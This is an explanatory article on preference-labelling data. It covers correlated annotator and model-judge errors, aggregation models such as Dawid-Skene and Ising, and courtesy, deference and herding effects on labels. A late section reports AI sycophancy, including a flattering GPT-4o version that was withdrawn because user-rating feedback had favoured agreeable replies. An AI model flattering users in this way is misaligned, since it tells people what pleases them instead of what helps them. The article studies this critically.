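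However, a distribution includes careless answers as well as sincere ones. If a developer ranks responses by the lowest 1% of predicted scores, as in that experiment, a few people clicking at random could change the ranking a lot.

Community Notes takes the opposite approach and looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. This system adds notes to misleading posts on the social network formerly called Twitter. Its basic formula splits each rating into four parts:

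rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The system estimates all of these from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their group. It displays a note only if the helpfulness term is high enough, and it counts support that follows the raters' viewpoints towards the slant term rather than the helpfulness term.

Suppose 90% of group X and 10% of group Y rate one note helpful, while 70% of each group rate another note helpful. On a panel that is 80% X and 20% Y, the divisive note has more approval overall, at 74% compared with 70%. But if X's viewpoint is +1 and Y's is −1, and we ignore the other terms, the divisive note has a helpfulness of only 0.5, with a slant of 0.4. The other note has a helpfulness of 0.7 and no slant, so it ranks higher.

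A developer could apply the same idea to preference labels and train only on pairs where both groups prefer the same response. This would keep Y from being outvoted, but it would discard half the pairs in the 80/20 example, including every pair that shows how the groups differ, so the chatbot would learn nothing about whether to be blunt or gentle. The method also needs much more overlap between annotators than most preference datasets have.

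### When is one label enough?

A chatbot often has to give one answer without knowing who is asking. Shirali and colleagues also point out that a developer may prefer a single policy on truth or safety to one that varies with the user. If a label records whether a sum is correct, giving X and Y separate answers would be a mistake.

Even when groups hold different norms, pooling everyone's votes can estimate a minority's answers better than the minority's own votes do. Suppose every annotator reports their group's norm correctly 80% of the time, and one of the five people who judged a pair belongs to the minority group Y. Her vote matches Y's norm 80% of the time. The majority vote of all five matches it 94% of the time on pairs where the groups agree, but only 15% of the time on pairs where they disagree. Overall, the majority vote is more accurate than her vote if the groups disagree on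 fewer than about 18% of pairs.

A single label is hardest to justify when groups differ often, or when a rare difference matters a great deal to a minority, as with the Pell Grants. Pooling also does more damage if the project rates its annotators against the pooled labels, because those in the minority may then lose their influence or their jobs.

A developer can measure how often groups differ before choosing a method. For example, ten people from X and ten from Y could judge the same 200 pairs. If the groups' majorities rarely differ, pooling saves money and gives more accurate labels. If they often differ on one subject, such as criticism of people's work, the developer could collect separate labels for that subject and pool the rest. The sample should include pairs in which one reply follows each norm, because annotators from Y can't show that they prefer gentle replies when both replies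 are blunt.

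## What goes wrong when annotators agree because of a shared influence?

Estimating reliability from agreement works only if annotators' errors are unrelated. Suppose the labelling screen shows Ben and Cleo a suggested answer, and both always accept it. The suggestion is right 60% of the time. Ana doesn't see it, and she is right 80% of the time. Ana and Ben are both right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so they agree on 56%:

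| Annotators | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Ben and Cleo | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The earlier formula for three annotators multiplies the two values that involve a person and divides by the one that doesn't:

Ana: a² = 0.12 × 0.12 / 1.00 = 0.0144, so a = 0.12 and her accuracy is 0.56

Ben: a² = 0.12 × 1.00 / 0.12 = 1, so a = 1 and his accuracy is 1.00

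Cleo's estimated accuracy is the same as Ben's. The method therefore rates the two annotators who copied the suggestion as perfect and Ana, the best annotator, as barely better than a coin toss. An accuracy of 1.00 has an infinite log-odds weight, so the pooled label always matches the suggestion, which is right 60% of the time. Majority vote does equally badly here, but the reliability estimates add false confidence. When Ana disagrees with the other two, the method gives her answer a probability of zero, although she is right 73% of the time.

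The problem is the accuracy estimates, not the weighted vote. With the true accuracies, Ana would have a weight of 1.39 and the other two would have a combined weight of 0.81, so the pooled label would match Ana's judgement.

Adding more items reduces sampling error, but the estimates still converge on the wrong values. The votes would be the same if Ben and Cleo were always right and the third annotator were right 56% of the time. Because the method assumes unrelated errors, it allows only two explanations for Ben and Cleo's perfect agreement: this one, and the reverse, in which they are always wrong and the third annotator is right 44% of the time.

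This happens even if Ben and Cleo each follow the suggestion on only 90% of pairs and depart from it independently on the rest. Their true accuracy is then 58%, but they agree with each other on 82% of pairs, and the method estimates that each is 90% accurate. The estimate for Ana is still 56%. These estimates correctly measure how often each person matches the suggestion. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) makes the general point that methods such as Dawid-Skene identify error rates against a latent variable, and that the assumption that this variable is the truth can't be tested from the votes.

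### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much information a panel loses when its errors are correlated. If k annotators' errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3, ten annotators count as 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7, independent annotators. A hundred count as about 3.26, and adding more can never raise the count above 1/r, or about 3.33.

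The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error counts as 1 and each correct label as 0, the share of the panel that is wrong is the average of these scores. When each score has variance v, that average has variance v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. A panel of k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) members with unrelated errors would have the same variance.

This derivation requires annotators to be about equally accurate and have equal votes, and r to be the correlation between their errors, not their votes. Two annotators who are each right 85% of the time with unrelated errors cast correlated votes, because both tend to choose the correct answer. If each response is better half the time, the correlation between their votes is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Using 0.49 as r would treat their shared knowledge as redundancy. Measuring the correlation between errors requires an answer key, which most preference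 data lacks.

The effective number of votes also doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Compare two imaginary panels whose members are right 77.5% of the time on average:

- On the first panel, annotators are right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, and half the pairs are hard.
- On the second, annotators are right 84% of the time on most pairs, but on 12% of pairs a misleading feature makes each of them wrong 70% of the time.

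On both panels, annotators' errors have a correlation of about 0.18, so ten annotators count as about 3.9 independent ones. But if the first panel is large enough, its majority will almost always be right, because most people are right even on hard pairs. The second panel's majority will keep getting about 12% of pairs wrong, however many people join.

Researchers have mostly applied the formula to panels of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine model judges on three datasets of language-inference questions and found that they were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. The first five judges supplied 90% of that. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the other two.

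*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses model judges to check product data, reports a better outcome with a similar number of effective votes. It combined 21 judge configurations whose errors had an average correlation of 0.36, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another prompt for a family already on the panel.

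*RoPoLL* (2026) found that the scores of 13 model judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on the preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and of 0.71 on UltraFeedback. It infers that even an unlimited panel of such judges would carry only as much information as about 2.0 independent votes on the HelpSteer datasets and 1.4 on UltraFeedback. The correlations appear to be between the judges' scores rather than their errors. If so, they partly reflect correct agreement, and the true limits are probably higher.

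### Putting dependence into the model

Instead of discounting the whole panel by one number, a developer can model which annotators tend to vote together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Each judge votes 1 or 0 on a yes-or-no question. If Jⱼ is judge j's vote and y is the latent answer, then:

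P(votes given y) ∝ exp(Σⱼ hⱼ(y) × Jⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ Wⱼₖ(y) × Jⱼ × Jₖ)

The first sum describes each judge separately, and a larger hⱼ makes judge j more likely to vote 1. The second sum runs over pairs of judges and adds the coupling Wⱼₖ only if both vote 1. With the other votes fixed, a vote of 1 from judge k multiplies the odds that judge j also votes 1 by exp(Wⱼₖ). A coupling of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, −1 divides them by about 2.7, and 0 leaves them unchanged. If every coupling is 0, the model is the Dawid-Skene model for two labels.

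If the couplings between judges are the same for both latent answers, they cancel when the model compares the answers. The best rule is then still a weighted vote, though the model estimates the weights differently. If the couplings differ between the answers, each pair of judges also gets its own weight, so their two votes together can count for more or less than the sum of the votes' separate weights.

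Balasubramanian and colleagues fit the model with EM, the method also used for Dawid-Skene. Computing the exact probabilities is too slow for large panels, so the M-step instead fits logistic regressions that each predict one judge's vote from the others'.

### An example where independence reverses the answer

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges and the same couplings for both answers. Judges 1 and 3 are alike, with a coupling of 4.46, while judge 2 seldom votes 1 when either of the others does. Both answers are equally common. The example gives the independent model each judge's true probability of voting 1:

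| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer is 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| When the answer is 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Suppose judge 1 votes 0 and the other two vote 1. The independent model multiplies the three judges' probabilities for each answer and gets 0.0023 for answer 0 and 0.0702 for answer 1, so it gives answer 1 a probability of 0.968. But judges 2 and 3 almost never vote 1 together, so this pattern is much rarer than the model predicts. Its true probability is 0.0048 if the answer is 0 and 0.0002 if the answer is 1, so the probability of answer 1 is only 0.038.

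This shows that correct accuracies aren't enough, but the example is unusual. Judges 1 and 3 do much worse than chance, since they vote 1 mostly when the answer is 0, and this pattern of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all eight patterns, the independent rule is right 83.8% of the time and the best rule 86.2%, so ignoring the dependence lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points.

### Why adding judges may not remove the loss

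A large panel of judges who beat chance is almost always right if their errors are unrelated. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that when errors are correlated, the rule that assumes independence can do worse than the best rule, even with infinitely many judges.

Their first theorem describes an extreme case. Each judge votes 1 half the time whatever the answer, so no judge is informative alone. If the answer is 0, the panel splits roughly evenly, but if it is 1, most judges vote the same way, whether for 1 or for 0. The independent rule cannot use this pattern, so it always guesses the more common answer. A rule that checks whether the vote is lopsided becomes almost perfect as the panel grows.

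In the second theorem, every judge beats chance. In one setting that Balasubramanian and colleagues simulated, about 16% of judges in a large panel vote 1 when the answer is 0. When the answer is 1, about 98% vote 1 on most items, but only about 2% do on the remaining 5% or so. The independent rule treats a vote of 98 to 2 for 0 as overwhelming evidence for 0. The best rule chooses 1, because the split would be about 84 to 16 if the answer were 0. Since 70% of the items have answer 1, the independent rule is wrong on about 3.7% of all items, no matter how many judges vote.

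The third theorem concerns a latent factor, an unobserved influence that varies by item and affects every judge's vote. Here too, the independent rule can remain worse than the best rule as the panel grows. In this case the best rule also keeps making mistakes, because on some items the shared factor is strong enough to mislead most of the panel.

The theorems show that a lasting loss is possible, but they don't show that it is typical. In each theorem the judges are interchangeable, and the loss depends on the two answers producing different patterns of votes. For preference labels, "first response" and "second response" are only positions. If the project randomises the order and annotators don't favour a position, swapping the responses swaps the votes. Majority vote is then the best rule for interchangeable annotators under the third theorem's model, and the independent rule also reduces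 to majority vote.

Weighting votes by each annotator's true accuracy can still produce poor labels when only some annotators share an influence. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators copy a suggestion that is right 60% of the time, while the other 25 judge independently, each with 80% accuracy. Even with accurate weights, the copied votes together usually outweigh the independent ones, so the pooled label is wrong on about 40% of pairs. Counting all the copied votes as one vote would make the label almost always right.

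### Results with six model judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the model with six language models as judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, two versions of Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They used three tasks:

- For relevance, the judges decided whether a passage from Wikipedia answered a question, on about 3,000 items.
- For toxicity, they judged 4,000 online comments.
- For summarisation, they judged 1,100 summaries of news articles, about half of which contained generated factual errors.

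The table shows average accuracy over 20 trials.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independent errors | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summarisation | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Allowing for dependence helped more than weighting the judges by accuracy. The weighted vote beat majority vote by 1 to 3 points, and separate couplings for each answer added another 7 or 8. Using the same couplings for both answers added 3 to 6 points over the weighted vote. This version also decides by a weighted vote, so its advantage must come from better weights or a better threshold between the two answers.

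The design of the tests makes the gains harder to interpret. The models learned without labels, but the researchers adjusted their settings by hand for best performance, which may have favoured the more flexible models. In the toxicity task, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of the human raters had said it was, so higher accuracy means closer agreement with a human majority that may have had shared influences of its own. The researchers also selected equal numbers of comments from four levels of human disagreement, so the set contains many contested cases.

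However, *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) reports that Donmez and colleagues had earlier tried a model with interactions between every pair of classifiers and found that it did not make predictions more accurate.

### What carries over to people

The basic problem applies to both people and models, since the arithmetic for Ben and Cleo doesn't depend on which they are. The size of the gain may differ, however. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggests that the shortage of independent votes it measured is specific to language models. Human annotators' errors are also correlated, if only because some items are hard for everyone, but they may overlap less than those of models trained on similar text.

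The extra benefit of separate couplings may not carry over to preference labels. If the responses are shown in random order and annotators have no position habits, swapping the responses leaves the couplings unchanged, so they should be the same for both answers. But in the three tests above, the two answers differ in kind. A subtly wrong summary may fool several judges at once in a way that a correct one can't.

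The biggest obstacle to using the full Ising model is getting enough data to fit it. The model needs one coupling for each pair of judges, or two if the couplings depend on the answer. For the six judges, who could all vote on every item, that means 15 or 30 couplings. MultiPref's 227 annotators would need at least 25,651, but most pairs of annotators have hardly any comparisons in common. The full model is therefore practical only for a small fixed panel, such as six people who all judge the same several thousand response pairs.

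### Fewer numbers to estimate

A latent-factor model needs far fewer numbers. It gives each item a hidden value z and each annotator a loading λ that measures how strongly z affects her:

P(annotator j votes for the first response) = σ(ηⱼ + λⱼ × z)

Here ηⱼ depends on the latent answer and the annotator. If z stood for how much longer the first response looks, an annotator with λ = 0 would ignore length, and one with a large λ would often choose the longer response. With one factor, the model needs only 227 loadings for 227 annotators.

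Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that when a shared factor is weak, the annotators' judgements approximately follow an Ising model in which the coupling between two annotators is the product of their loadings on that factor. For example, loadings of 0.5 and 0.4 give a coupling of 0.2. A strong factor creates dependence among three or more annotators that pairwise couplings can't describe.

Jaffe and colleagues instead divide annotators into groups. Each group has an unobserved "teacher", whose answers its members copy with some errors. Different teachers' errors are unrelated, and so are the members' copying errors. Ben and Cleo would form a group whose teacher is the suggestion.

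To find the groups from votes alone, the method compares covariances among sets of four annotators. Suppose Dan joins the panel. He doesn't see the suggestion, and his accuracy is 0.7. When both answers are equally common and annotators are equally accurate on each, the covariances are the values of 2 × agreement − 1. If everyone's errors were unrelated, these three products would be equal:

- Ana–Ben × Cleo–Dan = 0.12 × 0.08 = 0.0096
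- Ana–Cleo × Ben–Dan = 0.12 × 0.08 = 0.0096
- Ana–Dan × Ben–Cleo = 0.24 × 1.00 = 0.24

The third product is 25 times as large, so at least one of the pairs in it, Ana and Dan or Ben and Cleo, has related errors. On a larger panel, the method adds up such differences for every pair of annotators and groups annotators whose pairs have high totals. It then applies an ordinary independence-based method within each group to infer its teacher's answers. It applies the same method across teachers to infer the final answer, so Ben and Cleo's votes together count once.

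Jaffe and colleagues tested this on programs that detect cancer mutations in DNA, with about 100 programs and over 100,000 items in each dataset. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over the two labels.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Independent errors, estimated accuracies | Independent errors, true accuracies | Groups | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
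| S2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| S3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The independent method did no better with the programs' true accuracies than with its own estimates, so its remaining disadvantage came from treating related votes as separate evidence. Grouping also helped when only five programs could be chosen. Taking them from different groups gave an error of 2.8% on S2, compared with 4.1% for the five that seemed most accurate.

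Jaffe and colleagues' method works less well when the dependent group is large. In simulations with 20 classifiers and 10,000 items, its results were close to the best possible when up to six classifiers belonged to one dependent group, but got worse as the group grew to ten. An influence that affects half the panel may therefore be harder to detect than one that affects a quarter. The method is still used, for example in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), but human preference projects rarely have as much data as these simulations.

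A project may already know which annotators belong to the same group. Balasubramanian and colleagues consider group models a reasonable fit for crowd workers from different sources or organisations, but a poor fit for language models, whose training data and prompts overlap in many ways. Language models can still form visible groups by family. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or o3. The paper concludes that its four judges amounted to two lineages, and that agreement exaggerates reliability unless researchers calculate it across lineages. A preference project could likewise count agreement only between people from different vendors or training sessions.

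### Do different trios give the same estimates?

A project can also use the three-annotator formula to test for dependence. Any three of Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan are enough to estimate accuracies, so four people provide four separate sets of estimates:

| Trio | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Ben, Cleo, Dan | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Ana, Ben, Dan | 0.80 | 0.60 | – | 0.70 |
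| Ana, Cleo, Dan | 0.80 | – | 0.60 | 0.70 |

If the four annotators' errors were unrelated and there were enough data, each person's estimated reliability would be the same in every trio. Ben's is 1.00 in the trios that include Cleo and 0.60 in the one that doesn't, so the four annotators' errors can't all be unrelated.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) proposes this kind of test for classifiers, with a separate accuracy for each of the two labels. The researchers trained four classifiers on each of three public datasets, using different algorithms and features to keep the errors as unrelated as possible. On one dataset, estimates from different trios of classifiers agreed to within about 1 percentage point and were close to the true accuracies. On a spam dataset, errors were almost unrelated for one label and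 more strongly related for the other, and only the first label's estimates were good. On the third, the estimates were noisy for both labels. The researchers chose the runs that came closest to independence, so these results don't show how often the test works.

They also conjecture that if all four trios give consistent estimates, the classifiers' errors are uncorrelated. As worded, this can't hold for every answer key. Suppose all four people see the suggestion and each independently follows it on 90% of pairs. Every two of them agree on 82% of pairs, and every trio gives everyone an estimated accuracy of 90%. The estimates are consistent, but everyone's true accuracy is 58% and their errors are strongly correlated. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues found a similar gap for programs that predict a number instead of a label, where errors also pass the test if they are all equally correlated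 with each other.

The test can therefore detect an influence that affects some annotators but not one that affects everyone. It also needs many pairs that everyone has judged. With 500 such pairs, an agreement rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, which is large when Ben and Dan's expected rate of 54% is only 4 points above chance.

### Two explanations for the same votes

Even when a test finds dependence, it can't always tell who shares an influence and who shares knowledge. The four annotators' votes, in which only Ben and Cleo follow the suggestion, fit two explanations equally well:

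| | Ben and Cleo copy a suggestion | Ben and Cleo are experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's and Cleo's accuracy | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ana's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Dan's accuracy | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Why Ben and Cleo agree | Both accept the suggestion | Both know the answer |
| Why Ana and Dan agree | Both often know the answer | Both often follow the same misleading habit |

In the second explanation, the habit gives the right answer on 60% of pairs, and Ana follows it 80% of the time and Dan 70%. Every pattern of votes is then equally likely under both explanations, so we can't determine from the votes alone which one is correct.

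The Ising, factor and group models can all separate two sources of agreement, but they need an assumption to decide which one is the truth. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that their model isn't identifiable in general, which means different settings can produce the same votes. For example, a single group whose teacher is always right can't be distinguished from annotators with unrelated errors. Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, similarly note that sources may agree because they are all accurate, because they are all inaccurate or because they rely on similar decision processes.

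Adding annotators helps only if the developer knows something about them. If five newcomers side with Ana and Dan, they might know the answers or have the same habit. A developer could assume that people recruited separately don't share habits, but can't confirm this from the votes. A few answers from outside the panel can help more than thousands of extra votes. If those answers show that Ana was right on even one pair where she disagreed with Ben and Cleo, then Ben and Cleo can't be experts who always know the answer.

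## How do deference and courtesy enter preference labels?

Ben and Cleo agreed because both accepted a suggestion on the screen. Annotators can also agree because they all want to please whoever is asking (courtesy), or because they put someone else's judgement ahead of their own (deference). Most of the evidence comes from surveys, usability tests and websites, and little from preference-labelling projects. It is better for establishing that these influences exist than for estimating how much they affect reward models.

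### Courtesy towards the person asking

Jones (1963), in *The Courtesy Bias in South-East Asian Surveys*, described respondents who gave the answers they thought would please the interviewer. The best measurement of this effect with a choice between two options comes from a usability experiment in Bangalore, India. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, interviewed 250 male auto rickshaw drivers and 200 male university students.

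In the first experiment, each man watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones, one after the other. He then said which looked better, or that they looked the same. The interviewer told him that one phone used her new video player, and the order was random. One interviewer was a white foreigner who needed a translator to talk to the drivers, and the other was an Indian woman who had grown up in the neighbourhood.

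| Participants and interviewer | Chose the interviewer's clip | Chose the other clip | Said "same" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |
| All | 103 | 41 | 56 | 2.5 |

The overall bias is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the rows are less certain. Even the gap between 5.0 and 2.1 was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

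In the second experiment, the researchers made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 to 120 × 90 pixels and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither clip, the drivers preferred the good one by 38 to 4. When the foreign interviewer claimed the bad clip, they preferred the bad one by 27 to 19. When the local interviewer claimed it, they preferred the good one by 29 to 18. The students' preference for the good clip shifted less, from 47–1 to 38–10.

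Dell and colleagues write that drivers preferred an obviously inferior clip when the foreign interviewer claimed it, but a 27–19 split could easily arise by chance if the drivers were evenly divided. It is safer to conclude that the foreign interviewer could no longer tell from their answers which clip was better. The study also can't separate the effect of her status from that of having a translator present.

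In a Bradley-Terry model, choosing the interviewer's clip five times as often as an identical one corresponds to adding ln 5, or about 1.6, to its score. That bonus would reverse any preference for the other option weaker than 83%. The bonus may have been even bigger for the bad clip. A fivefold bonus would have reduced the drivers' preference for the good clip from 9.5 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, but they favoured the bad clip when it was the interviewer's. This is weak evidence, because only four drivers chose the bad clip in the baseline.

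Many participants gave detailed reasons for their choices. One student praised the better frame rate of one of two identical clips. Dell and colleagues think that such people really believed they saw a difference and weren't just being polite. This matters for preference projects that ask annotators to justify their choices, as HelpSteer3 and *PrivacyAlign* do. A written reason can show what an annotator noticed, but she can also write a convincing justification for a choice she made for some other reason.

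Most annotators never meet the developer, and they usually don't know which model wrote which response, so this kind of courtesy is probably much weaker in ordinary preference labelling than in a two-minute roadside interview. It becomes a risk when annotators compare a client's model with a competitor's and can tell which is which.

### Does courtesy depend on the country?

Survey researchers have mostly studied a related habit called yes-saying, or acquiescence, of agreeing with a statement whatever it says. An estimated 10% to 20% of respondents do it. Douglas Jackson demonstrated the habit by rewriting a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes so that every statement meant the opposite. People's scores on the two versions had a strong positive correlation because some people agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Consistent answers would have produced a negative correlation.

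Yes-saying varies between countries, even within Europe. *Response Styles in Rating Scales* (Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen, 2004) compared six European Union countries and found more of it in Greece, Italy and Spain than in Britain, France and Germany, so the variation is not simply between a polite East and a blunt West. *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles* (Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues, 2005) analysed 19 countries and found less yes-saying in more individualistic countries, as one might expect, but also in countries where people more readily accept differences in power. The second result should have gone the other way if yes-saying were simply deference to authority.

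The same people also answer differently depending on who asks. Drivers from one city favoured the foreign interviewer's clip by 5 to 1 and the local interviewer's by about 2 to 1. Dell and colleagues describe a small American study in which Indian graduate students gave more feedback on a website to an Indian interviewer than to an American one. They also cite work from Kenya, where some respondents admitted lying to interviewers from outside the community because they distrusted the interviewers' motives. In some less open African societies, people rate the government's performance more highly when they think the interviewer works for it, apparently out of fear. A favourable answer can therefore come from politeness, caution or a sincere opinion.

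This makes it a bad idea to correct ratings by nationality. A developer who subtracted ten points from every rating by an Indonesian annotator would penalise those whose ratings were sincere, and would leave a courteous Spanish annotator's ratings uncorrected. Country averages can also reflect how a vendor trains its staff, which was one explanation for why annotators used the scale differently in HelpSteer3's multilingual subset. It makes more sense to measure each annotator's habits in the setting where she works.

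### Deference to researchers and clients

A developer can build its own views into a panel even if every annotator answers sincerely. InstructGPT's researchers screened candidates partly by how often they ranked responses as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of about 75% agreement. Suppose half the candidates share the researchers' taste and agree with them on 85% of comparisons, while the other half agree on 65%. If each candidate ranks 40 test pairs and must match the researchers on at least 30, then 97% of the first group pass but only 12% of the second. Candidates who share the researchers' taste then make up 89% of the panel, and its members will agree with each other more than the original candidates would have.

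The InstructGPT data shows no sign of an effect this large. OpenAI hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These annotators agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened group did, and they preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate. Both groups came from a small pool of contractors, so the comparison is weak evidence about people outside it.

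Annotators may also set their own view aside after they are hired. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did fieldwork at two annotation companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria, and found that the interests and priorities of clients and managers heavily constrained how workers interpreted the data. When a case was ambiguous, the question was often what the client wanted. These companies labelled images rather than comparing chatbot responses, but the business relationship is similar in that the client pays and can send the work back.

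Whether an annotator should defer to a guideline depends on what the label is meant to record. Suppose a guideline tells annotators to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, and an annotator who likes long answers chooses the short one. She has done her job well if the label is meant to record the developer's policy, but if it is meant to record what people like, the label is wrong and the guideline caused the error. In both cases the rule is at least in writing, so anyone who uses the data can see what the annotators followed.

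Guessing is harder to detect. If the only guideline is "choose the more helpful response", an annotator may suspect that the client wants cautious answers and choose the refusal, though she finds it useless. Her colleagues may make the same guess. The labels then reflect a policy that nobody wrote and that the client may not hold. A developer can reduce this by asking annotators, on a sample of pairs, both which response better fits the guideline and which they would rather receive. If the answers often differ, the developer has to decide which one to train on. Annotators who fear for their jobs may adjust the second answer too, so it helps to hide from their manager who gave it.

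### Earlier votes and AI suggestions

People who can see earlier votes tend to follow them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomised experiment on a social news website, giving some new comments a false vote as soon as they appeared. A false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. Herding was much weaker for false downvotes, which had no lasting effect because other users corrected them.

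Following others does not necessarily make people more accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Swiss geography and crime, five times each. Some students saw other people's estimates between rounds. Their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become noticeably more accurate.

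Neither experiment used preference labels, but a simple calculation shows the effect on a panel. Suppose the population is evenly split over a pair of responses. Five people who vote privately will be unanimous about 6% of the time. If each of the last four copies the first vote with probability 0.3, and otherwise votes privately, this rises to 18%. A developer who treats a 5–0 vote as a clear preference will then be wrong about three times as often on such pairs. Annotation platforms can easily hide votes, but a reviewer who checks a colleague's label has usually seen it before judging the pair.

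An AI suggestion works like an earlier vote that every annotator sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave crowdworkers different forms of help from language models on complex, subjective labelling tasks. The workers took the suggestions often enough to shift the distribution of labels. The models then scored better when evaluated against those labels.

Suppose a model picks the right one of two labels 70% of the time, annotators working alone are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

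| | Annotators work alone | Annotators accept half the suggestions unread |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 80% | 75% |
| Labels that match the model | 62% | 81% |

The labels have become less accurate, but the model's apparent accuracy has jumped by 19 points.

What an AI assistant shows people seems to affect how much they defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an assistant for checking facts in model outputs, which made them more accurate overall. People relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, confidence and explanation, and used it more sensibly when it showed only search results and evidence. This task is closer to preference labelling than the social news experiment, since comparing responses includes checking facts, though it doesn't cover taste or norms.

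Annotators may also secretly consult a model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowdworkers used a language model on a summarising task. The temptation should be smaller when annotators only pick one of two responses, since that involves no writing, but it is greater in projects like HelpSteer3, where they must explain their judgements in writing. If many of them paste both responses into the same chatbot, the panel's votes partly copy that chatbot's opinion.

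### A liking for agreement and praise

Even when an annotator defers to nobody, deference can enter her label through a response that defers to her. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that whether a response matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response the annotator chose. The annotator in that dataset was also the user, so she was choosing a reply that agreed with her. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people rated flattering replies about their own conflicts as better and trusted them more.

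This is direct evidence about judgements of chatbot responses, unlike most of the evidence on courtesy. The preference for agreeable responses has also caused trouble in a real product. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. It explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable responses.

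Whether labels that favour flattery are wrong is debatable. They may be accurate as a record of what people enjoy reading, but they are inaccurate as a record of what helps people, as the annotator herself might agree a week later. A developer can reduce the problem by having someone other than the user judge the reply, since a stranger has less reason to enjoy praise for another person's poem. This doesn't help when the reply flatters a view that most annotators hold.

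### Which questions are exposed?

Which influence matters depends on what the developer asks. The table assumes that annotators can see who made a response only where this is stated.

| Question | Favour towards a named maker | Yes-saying | Liking for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is this response, out of 100? (maker named) | Raises the score | May raise all scores | Raises flattering responses |
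| Is this response acceptable? | None | Raises all approval rates | Raises flattering responses |
| Which response is better? (makers named) | Favours the named maker | None | Favours the flattering response |
| Which response is better? (makers hidden) | None, unless the style gives the maker away | None | Favours the flattering response |
| Is this suggested label right? | None | Favours the suggestion | Favours the flattering response if the suggestion does |

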